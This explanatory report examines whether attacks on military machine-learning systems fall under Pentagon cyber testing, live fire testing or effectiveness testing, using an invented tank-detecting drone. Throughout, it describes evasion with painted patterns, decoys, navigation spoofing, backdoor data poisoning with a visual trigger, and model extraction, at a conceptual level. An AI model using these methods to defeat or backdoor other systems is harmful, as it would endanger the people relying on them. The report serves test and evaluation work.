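# Whether attacks on military machine learning belong to cyber testing or to effectiveness testing

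## What do weapons testers mean by cyber testing and by effectiveness testing?

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of making a machine-learning model fail or reveal information by attacking its inputs, its training data or the model itself. Armed forces use such models to find targets and steer vehicles, so an enemy who can make the model fail may not need to shoot at the weapon. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) tests major weapons before buying them in quantity, and an attack on a model might fit into either of two established kinds of testing. In cyber testing, a team looks for ways to break into a system's computers and networks, and a team playing the enemy then tries to do it. In effectiveness testing, troops use the system on a realistic mission against a realistic opponent, and evaluators judge whether the troops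 could accomplish the mission.

### Why the tests are realistic, and who runs them

In an invented example, a small drone flies ahead of an infantry company, carrying a camera and a machine-learning model that recognises armoured vehicles. When the model finds one, the drone radios the vehicle's position to the operator. The contract requires the drone to recognise nine out of ten tanks from two kilometres away, and the manufacturer's engineers show that it does so on a clear day over a field of parked tanks. The army still knows little about how well a tired corporal will be able to use the drone in the rain, against an enemy that hides its tanks under netting and jams the radio.

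Congress wrote realistic testing into law through statutes of 1983 and 1986, which set out the duties of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The name refers to both the official and the office. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the purpose was to field weapons that work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities", which are usually cost and schedule.

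Four organisations share the work. The program office develops and buys the system. Its head, the program manager, is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense rule that governs these tests, also requires the program manager to find the resources for testing.

Developmental testers work alongside the engineers. Their aim, according to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, is to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. They have begun to write guidance for learning systems. Their office issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025. In September it finished the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers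 adversarial testing among other methods.

An operational test agency then runs the realistic tests. Each military department has one, which is independent of the program office and reports directly to the head of the service. DOT&E, which is part of the Secretary's staff, oversees these agencies. It had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025, and in the preceding fiscal year it approved 87 individual test plans and published 43 reports.

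DOT&E must approve the plan in writing before any operational test of a listed system begins, according to *Operational Testing*, Defense Acquisition University's guide for program staff. It must also report to the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress before a listed program goes beyond its first small production run. Typical users operate the equipment in operational tests. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would in war, and nobody may base the evaluation on computer modelling alone.

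Recent cuts have reduced the testing office's staff. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that, according to a watchdog, workforce reductions had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive. At the end of August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending the office's public reports and defended the cuts as saving money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) now keeps archived copies of the older annual reports and oversight lists.

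### The four verdicts

Evaluators reach up to four verdicts on a system, and the 2024 instruction defines each of them.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested, congested and constrained conditions. Because the measure applies to the unit, a drone with a superb camera is not effective if the company that flies it still runs into enemy tanks unexpectedly.

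Operational suitability is about whether troops can keep the system working in the field. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and compatibility with other equipment.

Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Testers divide it into susceptibility (how readily the enemy can find and engage the system), vulnerability (how badly a hit damages it) and recoverability (how well and how quickly it regains function). Cyber survivability is survivability against cyberattack.

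Lethality is what a weapon does to its target. It would apply to an armed version of the drone.

Much of the evidence on survivability and lethality comes from live fire testing. The term once meant firing munitions at a vehicle loaded for combat. Since December 2024, the department has defined it to include "non-kinetic" threats as well, such as cyberattack and electromagnetic attack.

In fiscal year 2025 DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems effective, 3 of 13 suitable and 6 of 12 survivable, and many of the rest earned a partial pass. Over the previous nine years, the shares were 53, 48 and 30 per cent respectively, but with only about a dozen systems a year, the differences mean little. DOT&E attributed the 2025 failures and partial passes on survivability primarily to weakness to cyberattack.

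### The two stages of cyber testing

Operational cyber testing has two stages. The first is the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment (cooperative assessment). DOT&E (2014) described it as an open examination of the system, meant to find all significant vulnerabilities and assess the risk that someone could exploit them. The testers read documents, inspect the hardware, interview staff, run automated scans and try passwords. Their findings can also substitute for the reconnaissance a patient enemy would do before attacking, which a test team seldom has months to do.

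In the second stage, the adversarial assessment, a cyber red team attacks while a unit carries out its mission. The red team has authority to act as a hostile cyber force against US military systems. The evaluators want to know whether the defenders notice the attack, how long they need to recover, and what happens to the mission in the meantime. For the drone, the cooperative team might scan the ground control station and try the passwords on the maintenance laptop. The red team might then try to seize the radio link while the company is out looking for tanks.

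Both stages remain in use. The 2025 *Cyber Handbook* of OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test agency, includes them, and in April 2025 the Navy began a cooperative assessment of systems for its new Columbia-class submarines.

The rules connect cyber testing with effectiveness testing. Under the 2024 instruction, evaluators must give "equal consideration" to survivability when they judge effectiveness, and their judgement of survivability must include the effect of an attack on effectiveness. Where a system has network defenders, they take part in the operational test as operators. A vulnerability is also defined by its consequences, as a weakness that someone could exploit to injure users or to reduce effectiveness or suitability. The department's examples list missing antivirus software alongside missing shielding and a lack of backup components.

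In 2014, DOT&E already classed the cooperative assessment as an operational test and wanted the system's security examined "in a fully operational context". If a hijacked radio link makes the company fail its mission, the drone is less effective, whichever team found the vulnerability. The two kinds of testing remain separate mostly in how the work is organised. Different people do them, with different skills and tools, and survivability is counted separately.

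### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

Effectiveness testing included tricking sensors long before machine learning became a concern. The Office of the Secretary of Defense set up a Center for Countermeasures in 1972, as guided weapons and the means of misleading them were spreading. A countermeasure is anything that impairs a weapon or sensor, such as smoke, a flare, a dummy target or a jamming signal. According to the U.S. Army, one of the centre's tasks is to determine how effective precision-guided weapons remain in an environment degraded by countermeasures.

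In a version of the centre's charter archived in 2012, the Department of Defense defined a precision-guided weapon as one that uses a sensor to detect energy from a target or reference point and, "through processing", produces the commands that guide it. An armed version of the drone would fit this definition, which does not distinguish between processing written by a programmer and processing produced by training.

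DOT&E manages the centre, which took part in 49 events in fiscal 2025. At one of them it supplied inflatable decoys for a contest in which military and industry drone teams had to identify targets. This was an experiment and did not produce a verdict on any weapon, but decoys were the right equipment for testing target identification. DOT&E also wants test ranges to have enough replica enemy vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that real crews would use, and more equipment to imitate enemy jamming of radar, satellite navigation and data links. These are requests for investment, so a given test may not have had such equipment.

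Testers put jamming in another category, electromagnetic warfare, which most people still call electronic warfare. This is the military use of electromagnetic energy to attack, protect or sense. It has its own specialists and equipment, but the results of jamming tests also count towards effectiveness and survivability.

### How a learned model differs from hand-written software

In hand-written software, a programmer states the rules. Rules for recognising a tank would have to describe how it looks from every angle, in every light, and partly hidden by every kind of bush. Engineers building a learned model instead collect thousands of images, label those that contain armoured vehicles, and run them all through a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. After each batch, a training procedure measures the error in the output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction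 that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and load the model onto the drone.

The model uses its weights, w, to compute a score, f(x, w), for each camera image x, and the drone reports a vehicle whenever the score is above a threshold t. Training sets w so that errors are low, on average, over the training images. This doesn't guarantee a correct result for an image unlike them, especially one that an enemy has built to cause an error.

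A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can usually rewrite the faulty line, but nobody can trace a missed tank to a single weight in a model. The usual repair is to train the model again with more data, which may disturb behaviour that was fine before. A model can also fail with no bug and no intruder, because something about the tank can bring f(x, w) below t even when every instruction runs as written. The drone still needs ordinary cyber testing, since its radio and flight controls contain plenty of hand-written software.

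### Five ways to attack the drone

An enemy can paint a pattern on a tank. If the pattern pushes the model's score below the threshold, the model misses a vehicle that a person might spot at once in the same picture. This is evasion, which means making an input or object that causes a trained model to give a wrong output. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each change of colour would move the score, and adjust the pattern until the score falls below the threshold. Paint on a real tank also has to work through dust, shadow and changing angles of view, so a pattern that works on a screen may not work outdoors.

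The enemy can also set out decoys, which are objects that imitate a target closely enough to pass for one. The model labels an inflatable dummy as a tank, and an operator looking at the same image may well make the same mistake.

False navigation signals are a case of sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a convincing false signal, such as a fake satellite-navigation signal or radar return. Spoofing differs from jamming, which drowns out the true signal. When the navigation signal is false, the model may correctly recognise a real tank while the drone reports it in the wrong valley.

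Data poisoning happens earlier, perhaps years before the drone flies. The attacker alters the data that engineers use to train, validate or test the model, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Somebody with access to the image collection could add pictures of tanks with a small white triangle on them and label each one a lorry. Training then builds the association between triangle and lorry into w. The drone still does well on ordinary tanks, so it passes ordinary tests, but it mistakes a real tank for a lorry when the enemy has painted a white triangle on it.

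Extraction is copying a model, or recovering information about it or its training data, usually by querying it with many inputs and recording the outputs. An enemy who captures a drone might have plenty of time to do this. Extraction doesn't directly cause the model to miss a tank, but the enemy can then use the copy to test evasion patterns.

Evasion patterns, decoys and many spoofed signals alter what reaches the sensors, poisoning alters w through the training data, and extraction changes nothing in the drone. Only some of these attacks require anyone to break into a computer, but all of them can help to defeat the company's mission, directly or indirectly. Testers therefore have to decide which of them to treat as cyberattacks and which to treat as part of the realistic enemy that any effective weapon has to face.

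Classifying an attack as a cyber or effectiveness matter determines who tests for it and what they have to prepare. If the painted pattern is a cyberattack, the job goes to a red team that is certified to attack networks but may not be equipped to paint vehicles. If it is enemy camouflage, the operational test agency has to get painted vehicles onto the range and the program manager has to budget for them. With the poisoned images, the risk lies in leaving the test to a range crew, who could fly the drone for a month without ever showing it a white triangle. The classification also affects which verdict a failure appears under, and so what the Secretary and Congress learn about it. If the cyber testers and the range crew each assume the other is testing for an attack, nobody tests for it.

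## Where do the Pentagon's own rules put attacks on machine learning?

Pentagon documents issued between December 2024 and February 2026 put attacks on machine learning in several categories. Resistance to attack is a measure of the model's performance and an input to the effectiveness verdict, while the attacks themselves are a subject for live fire testing and a cyber risk. Poisoning appears in almost every category. Live fire testing must cover evasion, but the newest cyber manual does not name it.

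Two offices wrote these rules. DOT&E wrote the manuals on operational and live fire testing, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing, produced three guidebooks in 2025 and a cyber manual in 2026. The guidebooks are advisory, but testers must follow the manuals unless an authorized official approves an exception.

### Five passages in the manual on AI

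The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its five main passages on hostile action against a system each cover a different part of testing.

| Paragraph | Part of testing | What it covers | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.b | Measuring the model's performance | "Robustness against adversarial inputs" | Testing "will involve" it |
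| 3.2.b | Tracking the model during training and testing | Performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks" | Testing "may include" it |
| 3.3.a | Judging effectiveness and suitability | Security, such as having few vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace | It "will" inform both verdicts |
| 3.4 | Live fire testing | Counter-AI techniques, poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Testing "must" include them |
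| 4.1.b | Writing operational and live fire test plans | Data poisoning, whether malicious or accidental | Plans "must" account for it |

The manual's passage on performance lists robustness with accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real tanks that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported tanks that are real. Suppose the drone from the earlier example flies over 100 tanks and the model reports 95, of which 90 are real. Recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and precision is 90/95 ≈ 0.95. The manual has no formula for robustness, but testers could paint the enemy's pattern on the same 100 tanks and repeat the flight. If the model now finds 40 of them, recall has dropped to 0.40. Testers would then be treating the pattern as another condition in which the model has to work, like rain or dusk.

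Operational test agencies must collect data on effectiveness, and their evaluation of security must also inform the verdict on it. The example in the text, "minimizing vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace", fits a hijacked maintenance laptop better than a tank painted to fool a drone. The glossary defines security partly as resistance to "intentional, unauthorized" acts. Painting the tank is intentional, but an enemy does not need authorisation to paint his own tank, so it is unclear whether evasion is a security matter under this definition.

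The live fire paragraph has the longest list of attacks and the firmest wording. It also tells testers to consider the "expanded attack surface" of the data, the model and the sensing. An attack surface is all the points where an enemy could attack a system. An intruder might reach the data and the model through a network, but an enemy can attack the drone's camera by putting something in front of it. The paragraph does not limit live fire testing to attacks that involve a computer intrusion.

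The glossary is less precise than the list it supports. It defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails to work as intended, which covers a painted pattern and arguably an inflatable decoy. Interrogation covers any querying of an AI system, hostile or not. Extraction is defined as using AI to retrieve information from data, as an intelligence analyst does, which has little to do with stealing a model. "Counter-AI techniques" has no entry. Because the live fire paragraph is about surviving attacks, "extraction" there must have the hostile sense, but a program office that wanted to do the minimum could argue otherwise.

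Poisoning appears again in the requirements for test plans, which apply to both operational and live fire testers. Plans must allow for anything in a realistic environment that could push the system outside its expected limits, including "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". A plan therefore has to deal with bad data whether or not an enemy put it there, although the glossary calls poisoning a type of attack.

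The manual gives testers some of what they would need to look for poisoning. Program managers must ensure that testers can see the training data. Testers must also have an independent test dataset that developers never see and that shares no items with the data developers used. It should contain new kinds of example and allow for erroneous inputs. Keeping the dataset from developers stops them from tuning the model to the test. The dataset would expose the drone with the poisoned training images only if somebody thought to include tanks with white triangles on them.

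### The models that the AI manual leaves out

In the Department of Defense's AI manual, DOT&E concentrated on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, as they did with the drone's tank detector. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. DOT&E intends to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

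If engineers used reinforcement learning to teach the drone to dodge ground fire, the live fire paragraph would not require anyone to test that part of the software against poisoning. The same is true of a language model that summarizes the drone's sightings for the company commander. Both would still come under the general survivability rules, which cover every kind of system but contain much less about AI.

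The manual excludes generative AI, but test plans still have to account for hallucinations, which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful "generated content". This untidy boundary is a reason not to rely too much on any single word in the manual.

### How live fire testing came to include software

In December 2021, Congress widened live fire testing by telling the Pentagon to extend survivability and lethality testing to non-kinetic threats, which work by means other than physical impact or blast. The instruction is in Section 223 of Public Law 117-81, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. DOT&E cites that section as an authority for both the AI manual and the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which contains the detailed procedures. The AI manual requires live fire testers to follow those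 procedures when they test against evasion, poisoning and the other attacks on machine learning.

Live fire testing in this wider sense starts with components and works up to the whole system. Like cyber testing, it has cooperative and adversarial tests. The adversarial tests must be part of either operational testing or integrated testing (in which several organisations share the test data). For the drone, a cooperative test might run thousands of doctored images through the model in a laboratory, while an adversarial test might put painted tanks in front of the infantry company.

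Evaluators may therefore meet a live fire requirement with data from operational tests, including tests of countermeasures, rather than run a separate trial. The results still count towards effectiveness.

It is somewhat awkward to describe the painted tank as a survivability problem. The manual has testers examine susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability for each category of threat. Susceptibility might be how easily the enemy can get a working pattern in front of the camera, vulnerability how far recall falls, and recoverability how soon the operator notices and starts searching the video by eye. The steps fit, but the drone returns undamaged, and the company commander would probably say that it cannot find tanks.

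If the drone carried a weapon, the pattern could also affect the lethality verdict. Planners of lethality tests have to consider how enemy countermeasures, defences and tactics reduce a weapon's effect on its target. Paint that keeps the weapon from finding its target seems to be such a countermeasure.

### What is an "AI-based threat"?

The Department of Defense's survivability manual lists kinetic, cyber, electromagnetic, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples of what testers should represent. A final group covers any other relevant threats, such as "AI-based threats" and "data storage targets". Whatever its reasons, DOT&E listed AI-based threats separately from cyber and electromagnetic threats.

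The same separation appears in the instructions for operational test agencies, which must represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. A cyber red team represents contested cyberspace, but AI-based threats fall under a later item for other relevant threats, so the wording does not automatically make them the red team's job.

The manual does not define the phrase. It could mean threats that use AI, such as a swarm of enemy drones that selects its own targets, or attacks on AI, such as the painted pattern. The first reading fits the usual sense of "based" better. It also fits the rest of the list better, since the other categories describe what the enemy attacks with. "Data storage targets" supports this reading too, because DOT&E used the word "targets" there to name something that gets attacked.

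The phrase can arguably be read more widely. The AI manual refers testers to the survivability manual for procedures on evasion, poisoning and extraction, so those attacks must fit somewhere in the survivability manual's scheme. Some attacks also fit both meanings, such as when an enemy uses one AI system to design tank paint meant to fool another.

The narrower reading is more likely, though the wording doesn't settle it. Under either reading, live fire testers must include evasion because the AI manual requires it. The final group is also open-ended, so a painted pattern could count as another relevant threat even if it is not an AI-based one. The choice of reading does affect how much help the planners get, because the live fire working group must include experts on AI-based threats. Under the narrower reading, those experts might specialize in drone swarms and know nothing about fooling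 image classifiers.

Even on the wider reading, AI has no testing track of its own. DOT&E suggests that programs may need separate working groups and test plans for different categories of threat, but its examples are kinetic, cyber, electromagnetic, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. The appendix has detailed planning instructions for those categories and none for AI-based threats, so a planner who wants to put a painted tank on the range has to adapt instructions written for another kind of threat.

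### AI on the list of attack surfaces

Another part of the survivability manual suggests that attacks on machine learning belong to cyber testing. Before testing, a team carries out a mission-based risk assessment. The team breaks the mission down into the functions it depends on, identifies where an enemy could interfere with them, and recommends which attack scenarios to test. The Department of Defense supplies a table of twelve "evolving attack surface elements" to help with this.

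One of the twelve is "AI, Machine Learning, and Big Data Applications". The team should consider "adversarial AI/data attacks (e.g., data poisoning)" and the "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks". Poisoning is the only attack on a model that the entry names. "Adversarial AI" is broad enough to include evasion and extraction, but readers would need to know about those attacks already.

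Most of the other entries in the table are familiar to cyber testers, such as cloud services, network interfaces, software factories (the tools and processes for building software) and the supply chain. Even the entry on the electromagnetic spectrum covers cyberspace attacks that travel through it. This suggests that whoever compiled the table thought of attacks on AI as a cyber problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because the risk assessment uses the table for non-kinetic threats in general. The table's instruction is also only to "consider" these attacks, whereas the live fire paragraph in the AI manual requires testing against them.

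### How developmental testers divide the problem

Guidance for developmental testers, who test the model first, divides the attacks differently. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems discusses adversarial testing mainly as a way to characterise performance, because the usual statistical estimates may miss the worst failures. Testers normally choose a range of conditions, such as near and far or bright and dim, and estimate performance between them. This works if performance changes smoothly, but a learned model's output can change sharply after a tiny change in its input, so the estimates may be too optimistic.

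The guidebook recommends searching for those failures with a program that tries one input, uses the result to choose the next, and continues until it finds cases in which the model fails. An enemy designing an evasion pattern might do much the same. But the guidebook's search is meant to find weaknesses whatever their cause, and testers can run it without an enemy or a theory of how one would behave.

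"Robustness" also has two meanings, according to the guidebook. Some engineers use it to mean insensitivity to small changes, and others to mean that the worst case is still acceptable. In the notation of the previous section, the drone reports a vehicle in image x when the score f(x, w) is above the threshold t. The model is robust at x in the first sense if f(x + d, w) stays above t for every change d smaller than some limit. A model could pass a test of this kind and still miss a camouflaged tank, because bold stripes across the whole tank are not a small change to the image.

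The term "adversarial testing" is just as ambiguous. In the guidebook, both it and "red-teaming" can mean a computer search for inputs that cause trouble. In operational cyber testing, a red team is a group of people who attack networks. Two teams could therefore both truthfully report adversarial testing of the drone even if neither had painted a tank. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also lists adversarial testing alongside statistical techniques and continuous testing.

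The Department of Defense's AI guidebook instead puts poisoning on a checklist for verifying data, along with correct labels, suitable formatting and freedom from unwanted bias. The people who check the quality of the images are thus also supposed to check for tampering. For "AI-specific cyber risks", the guidebook refers readers to a forthcoming third version of the Pentagon's guidebook on cyber developmental testing, but it does not explain which risks these are or whether they include poisoning.

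The guidebook also describes an older rule, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, that clearly treats enemy action as part of effectiveness testing. The directive requires a panel to review a proposed weapon before formal development starts. Among other things, the panel verifies that test plans can establish the weapon's reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". The AI manual requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies, as it would to a version of the drone that chose and attacked its own targets.

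### The cyber manual of February 2026

The third version of the cyber guidebook came out in June 2025, according to Standard (2025), the deputy director for cybersecurity in the developmental test office. A binding manual on the same subject had passed legal review by the end of July. The under secretary for research and engineering approved the manual in February 2026, and it took effect on 25 February as Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026). Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported that the manual expands the focus on attack surfaces and supply chains and increases the need for qualified staff and tools.

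It includes a table with the same title and twelve subjects as the one in the survivability manual, but the entry on AI is more specific. Under that entry, testers should consider "training and model parameter data poisoning" and "model extraction attacks", as well as the altered analytics and "other attacks" listed in the manual. Evasion is again missing, unless it counts as one of the "other attacks".

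The cyber manual defines poisoning more broadly than the AI manual, which limits it to data. Because the cyber manual's entry also refers to model parameters, it seems to cover an intruder who edits the finished weights without changing the images. The intruder would need access to the file where the engineers store the weights, which makes this a much more conventional cyber problem.

A cyber working group has to turn the entry into a test. For the drone, it would first use the table to list the image collection and the weights file as places an enemy might attack. It would then run a risk assessment, in which people playing attackers and defenders work through scenarios with operators and engineers. One scenario might involve a contractor's employee secretly adding mislabelled pictures of tanks to the training images. If the group judged the effect on the mission serious, it would give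 the scenario priority and choose a type of test for it.

The Department of War's cyber manual describes 26 types of test, from bug bounties to reverse engineering, but none is specifically for AI. Supply chain testing could help trace where the images came from. In threat hunting, testers search a system for hidden threats and may feed it many automatically generated inputs to set off hidden triggers. This comes closest to a test for the white triangle, but it is meant for software, firmware, compilers and development pipelines. The drone's trigger is in the model's weights, and the generated inputs might never include a tank with the right mark.

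False sensor signals fit more clearly into cyber testing. One of the 26 types covers the overlap between cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, and testers should treat radio waveforms and antenna openings as possible routes of attack. They could examine a false satellite-navigation signal under this type, although the survivability manual has a separate category for electromagnetic threats.

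The cyber manual covers more kinds of AI than the AI manual. It applies to all the department's systems, from early research to those already in service, with no exception for reinforcement learning or generative AI. The language model that summarises sightings is outside the AI manual's live fire requirement, but cyber testers still have to consider whether someone has poisoned it or could copy it. For the kinds of AI that DOT&E left out, poisoning and extraction are more clearly part of cyber testing than of operational testing, and neither explicitly covers evasion.

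The cyber manual does not assign these attacks to cyber testers alone. It says that cyber developmental testing does not replace live fire or operational testing, that its data must inform the evaluations of survivability, effectiveness and suitability, and that its working groups should include AI experts where appropriate. A tester could obey all of these documents at once, because none of them forbids testing the same attack in more than one category. But they do not make one organisation responsible for following a given attack from the training data to the battlefield. For the poisoned images, the people who verify the data, the cyber testers, the live fire testers and the operational testers all have a role. For the painted tank, live fire testers have the firmest duty but no detailed instructions for carrying it out.

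### Whether the rules still stand

The newest evidence that DOT&E's 2024 rules remain in force is a Department of War instruction that took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers testing of the tools that US forces use for operations in cyberspace. It directs testers to follow the 2024 instruction on operational and live fire testing and the survivability manual, so both were still current. It is weaker evidence for the AI manual, which the same passage does not cite. The new cyber manual of February 2026 left the operational and live fire requirements in place.

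## What makes something a cyberattack, and do attacks on a model qualify?

The Pentagon's manuals mostly classify attacks by listing them, and the lists do not match. A definition should be more useful because testers can apply it to any attack, including one nobody foresaw. The survivability manual defines the main terms, but a painted tank meets only parts of the definitions.

### The official definitions

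The Department of Defense defines cyberspace in the manual's glossary as a global domain made up of "interdependent networks of information technology infrastructures and resident data". Cyberspace includes the internet, ordinary computers and embedded processors, such as the one that runs the tank detector in the drone.

A cyberspace attack consists of "actions taken in cyberspace" that either noticeably degrade, disrupt or destroy something there, or manipulate it in a way that causes a loss in the physical world.

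The painted pattern has the right kind of effect. It pushes the score f(x, w) below the threshold t inside an embedded processor, and the infantry company then runs into a tank that the drone should have found. But on the natural reading, the action itself must also take place in cyberspace, and the enemy acted by painting in a field, so the pattern does not qualify. Its effect may also fail to be "noticeable", because a missed tank sets off no alarm, and the better the pattern works, the less the operator has to notice. However, the drafters probably only wanted to exclude trivial effects.

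The poisoned images fit the definition of a cyberspace attack much better. The image collection is resident data, the attacker alters it where it is stored, and the drone then reports a tank as a lorry on the battlefield. Extraction, in which an enemy copies the model, is not a cyberspace attack even when it is done over a network, because it degrades nothing.

Copying is still a cybersecurity problem, because the manual defines cybersecurity more widely, as protecting and restoring computers, communications systems and the information in them, and preventing damage to them. The aim is to ensure availability, integrity, confidentiality, authentication (checking that users and data are genuine) and nonrepudiation (being able to prove who did what). The definition does not restrict where the attacker acts, so a painted pattern could be a cybersecurity problem if a wrong answer from an undamaged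 computer counts as a loss of integrity.

Electromagnetic attack is the use of electromagnetic energy, directed energy or anti-radiation weapons against people, facilities or equipment, with the intent of degrading, neutralising or destroying the enemy's ability to fight. A transmitter that sends the drone a false satellite-navigation signal clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether paint does. The manual's electromagnetic spectrum runs "from zero to infinity", so it includes the visible light that a painted tank reflects. But if reflecting sunlight counts as using electromagnetic energy, then so does hanging a net over the tank, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended the definition to cover nets.

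### Five criteria

The definitions combine three criteria: where the attacker acts, what he damages and what the consequences are. The table applies each of these separately to the attacks on the drone, along with two more criteria that lawyers and security researchers use.

| Criterion | Painted pattern | Decoy | False navigation signal | Poisoned images | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a computer | No | No | Doubtful | Usually | Depends on the method |
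| Route | Physical scene | Physical scene | Spectrum | Usually a network | Network or captured drone |
| Property harmed | Integrity of the output | Integrity of the output | Integrity of the position data | Integrity of the data and weights | Confidentiality |
| Kind of flaw | Statistical | Statistical, or none | In the receiver, not the model | Poorly guarded data, then statistical | Too much revealed by the outputs |
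| Effect on the mission | Missed tank | False report | Tank reported in the wrong place | Marked tank taken for a lorry | None until the enemy uses the copy |

### Breaking in or tricking

In everyday speech, hacking means getting into a computer without permission. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, similarly penalises people who access a protected computer without authorisation. It also penalises those who damage one by sending it "a program, information, code, or command". Prosecutors are unlikely to charge enemy soldiers under this law, but it is useful here because judges and lawyers have had to decide, case by case, what counts as hacking.

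*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the law to invented cases based on real research. In one case, the founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs, and the resulting crash injures someone. The law would almost certainly apply if he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software. The altered sign arguably transmits information to the car, but the founder bypassed no security measure, and Calo and colleagues thought it "a stretch" to treat a small change in the visible world as a transmission.

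In another of their cases, a shoplifter wears make-up that causes a shop's face-recognition model to identify her as someone else, while the staff see her as she is. Her legal position is very close to the founder's, although she has every right to put make-up on her own face. The enemy tank crew resemble the shoplifter more than the founder, because the tank belongs to them. Calo and colleagues concluded that the law was unclear in all of these cases.

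Real cases also support both answers. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable, because he had not circumvented any security. In *United States v. Mitra*, the defendant jammed the radio system of a police and emergency dispatch centre, and the court treated his radio signal as a transmission under the law. The painted pattern is more like the sequence of buttons, and the false navigation signal is more like the jamming.

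*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reached a firmer conclusion about evasion. In its example, a customer sends doctored pictures to a paid image-recognition service. The customer is unlikely to be liable, because he gets past no technical barrier and does no "damage" in the legal sense. Copying the service's model through repeated queries was harder to judge, because courts disagreed about whether breaking a service's terms of use counted as exceeding authorised access. The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would read the law narrowly, and the Court did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

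In war, it is more useful to ask whether an attacker gets into the computer than whether he has permission, because an enemy never has permission to interfere with the drone. The Department of Defense's survivability manual requires planners of a cyber test to state what access the attacker has at the start, which can be no physical, login or network access at all. A red team starting with no access would try to get into the computer, but the crew painting the tank, who also start with none, don't need to.

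Poisoning usually, but not always, passes this test. Calo and colleagues described a start-up that invites the public to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious and uses the ratings to train a credit-scoring model. Teenagers send in thousands of skateboarding pictures rated as cautious, and one of them, whose own page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan. If the drone's engineers collected tank pictures from the public internet, an enemy could likewise poison the training data by posting mislabelled ones.

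### Network, spectrum or scene

It is often easier to establish how an attack reached a system than whether someone exceeded their permission. A stolen password lets an attacker in over a network, a false navigation signal arrives over the radio spectrum, and the painted pattern reaches the drone's camera as light from an ordinary scene. If only attacks over networks count as cyberattacks, the painted pattern does not qualify.

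This distinction is much less clear in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, also runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave on computer networks, and links the two catalogues. In the 2026 version of ATLAS, 14 of the 16 tactics (the aims an attacker pursues at each stage) have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it.

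MITRE defines access to a model broadly, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the place where its data is collected. According to MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, an attacker can influence a model by changing what its sensors pick up. Under *Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE lists patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, disguises and decoys, along with laser pointers and light bulbs for disrupting sensors. By this standard, someone who can paint a tank under a drone's flight path has access to the drone's model.

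The broad meaning suits a catalogue that helps defenders think of attacks they might have missed. It is less suitable for dividing work between test teams, because everything in front of the camera, even ordinary netting, would count as a route of cyberattack. The catalogue's entry on evasion, MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, is closer to conventional hacking. Its examples are of attackers who fool virus detectors, network scanners or biometric logins, often as a step towards getting into a computer. Fooling the drone's tank detector does not give the attacker access to any computer system.

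### Two meanings of integrity

Security specialists have traditionally sorted attacks by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use the same headings in a classification for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), except that "privacy" replaces confidentiality. Extraction compromises privacy. Evasion violates integrity, which means deliberately making a system perform badly against its objectives and give the outputs the attacker wants. Poisoning can violate integrity or availability, depending on whether the attacker wants particular errors or a model that is generally useless.

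Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker has to control. An attacker using the painted pattern needs to control only what the model sees in use. The poisoned images with the white triangle are an example of backdoor poisoning, which usually requires control of both the training data and the scene in front of the camera. A team that tested only the network or only the battlefield would miss part of this attack.

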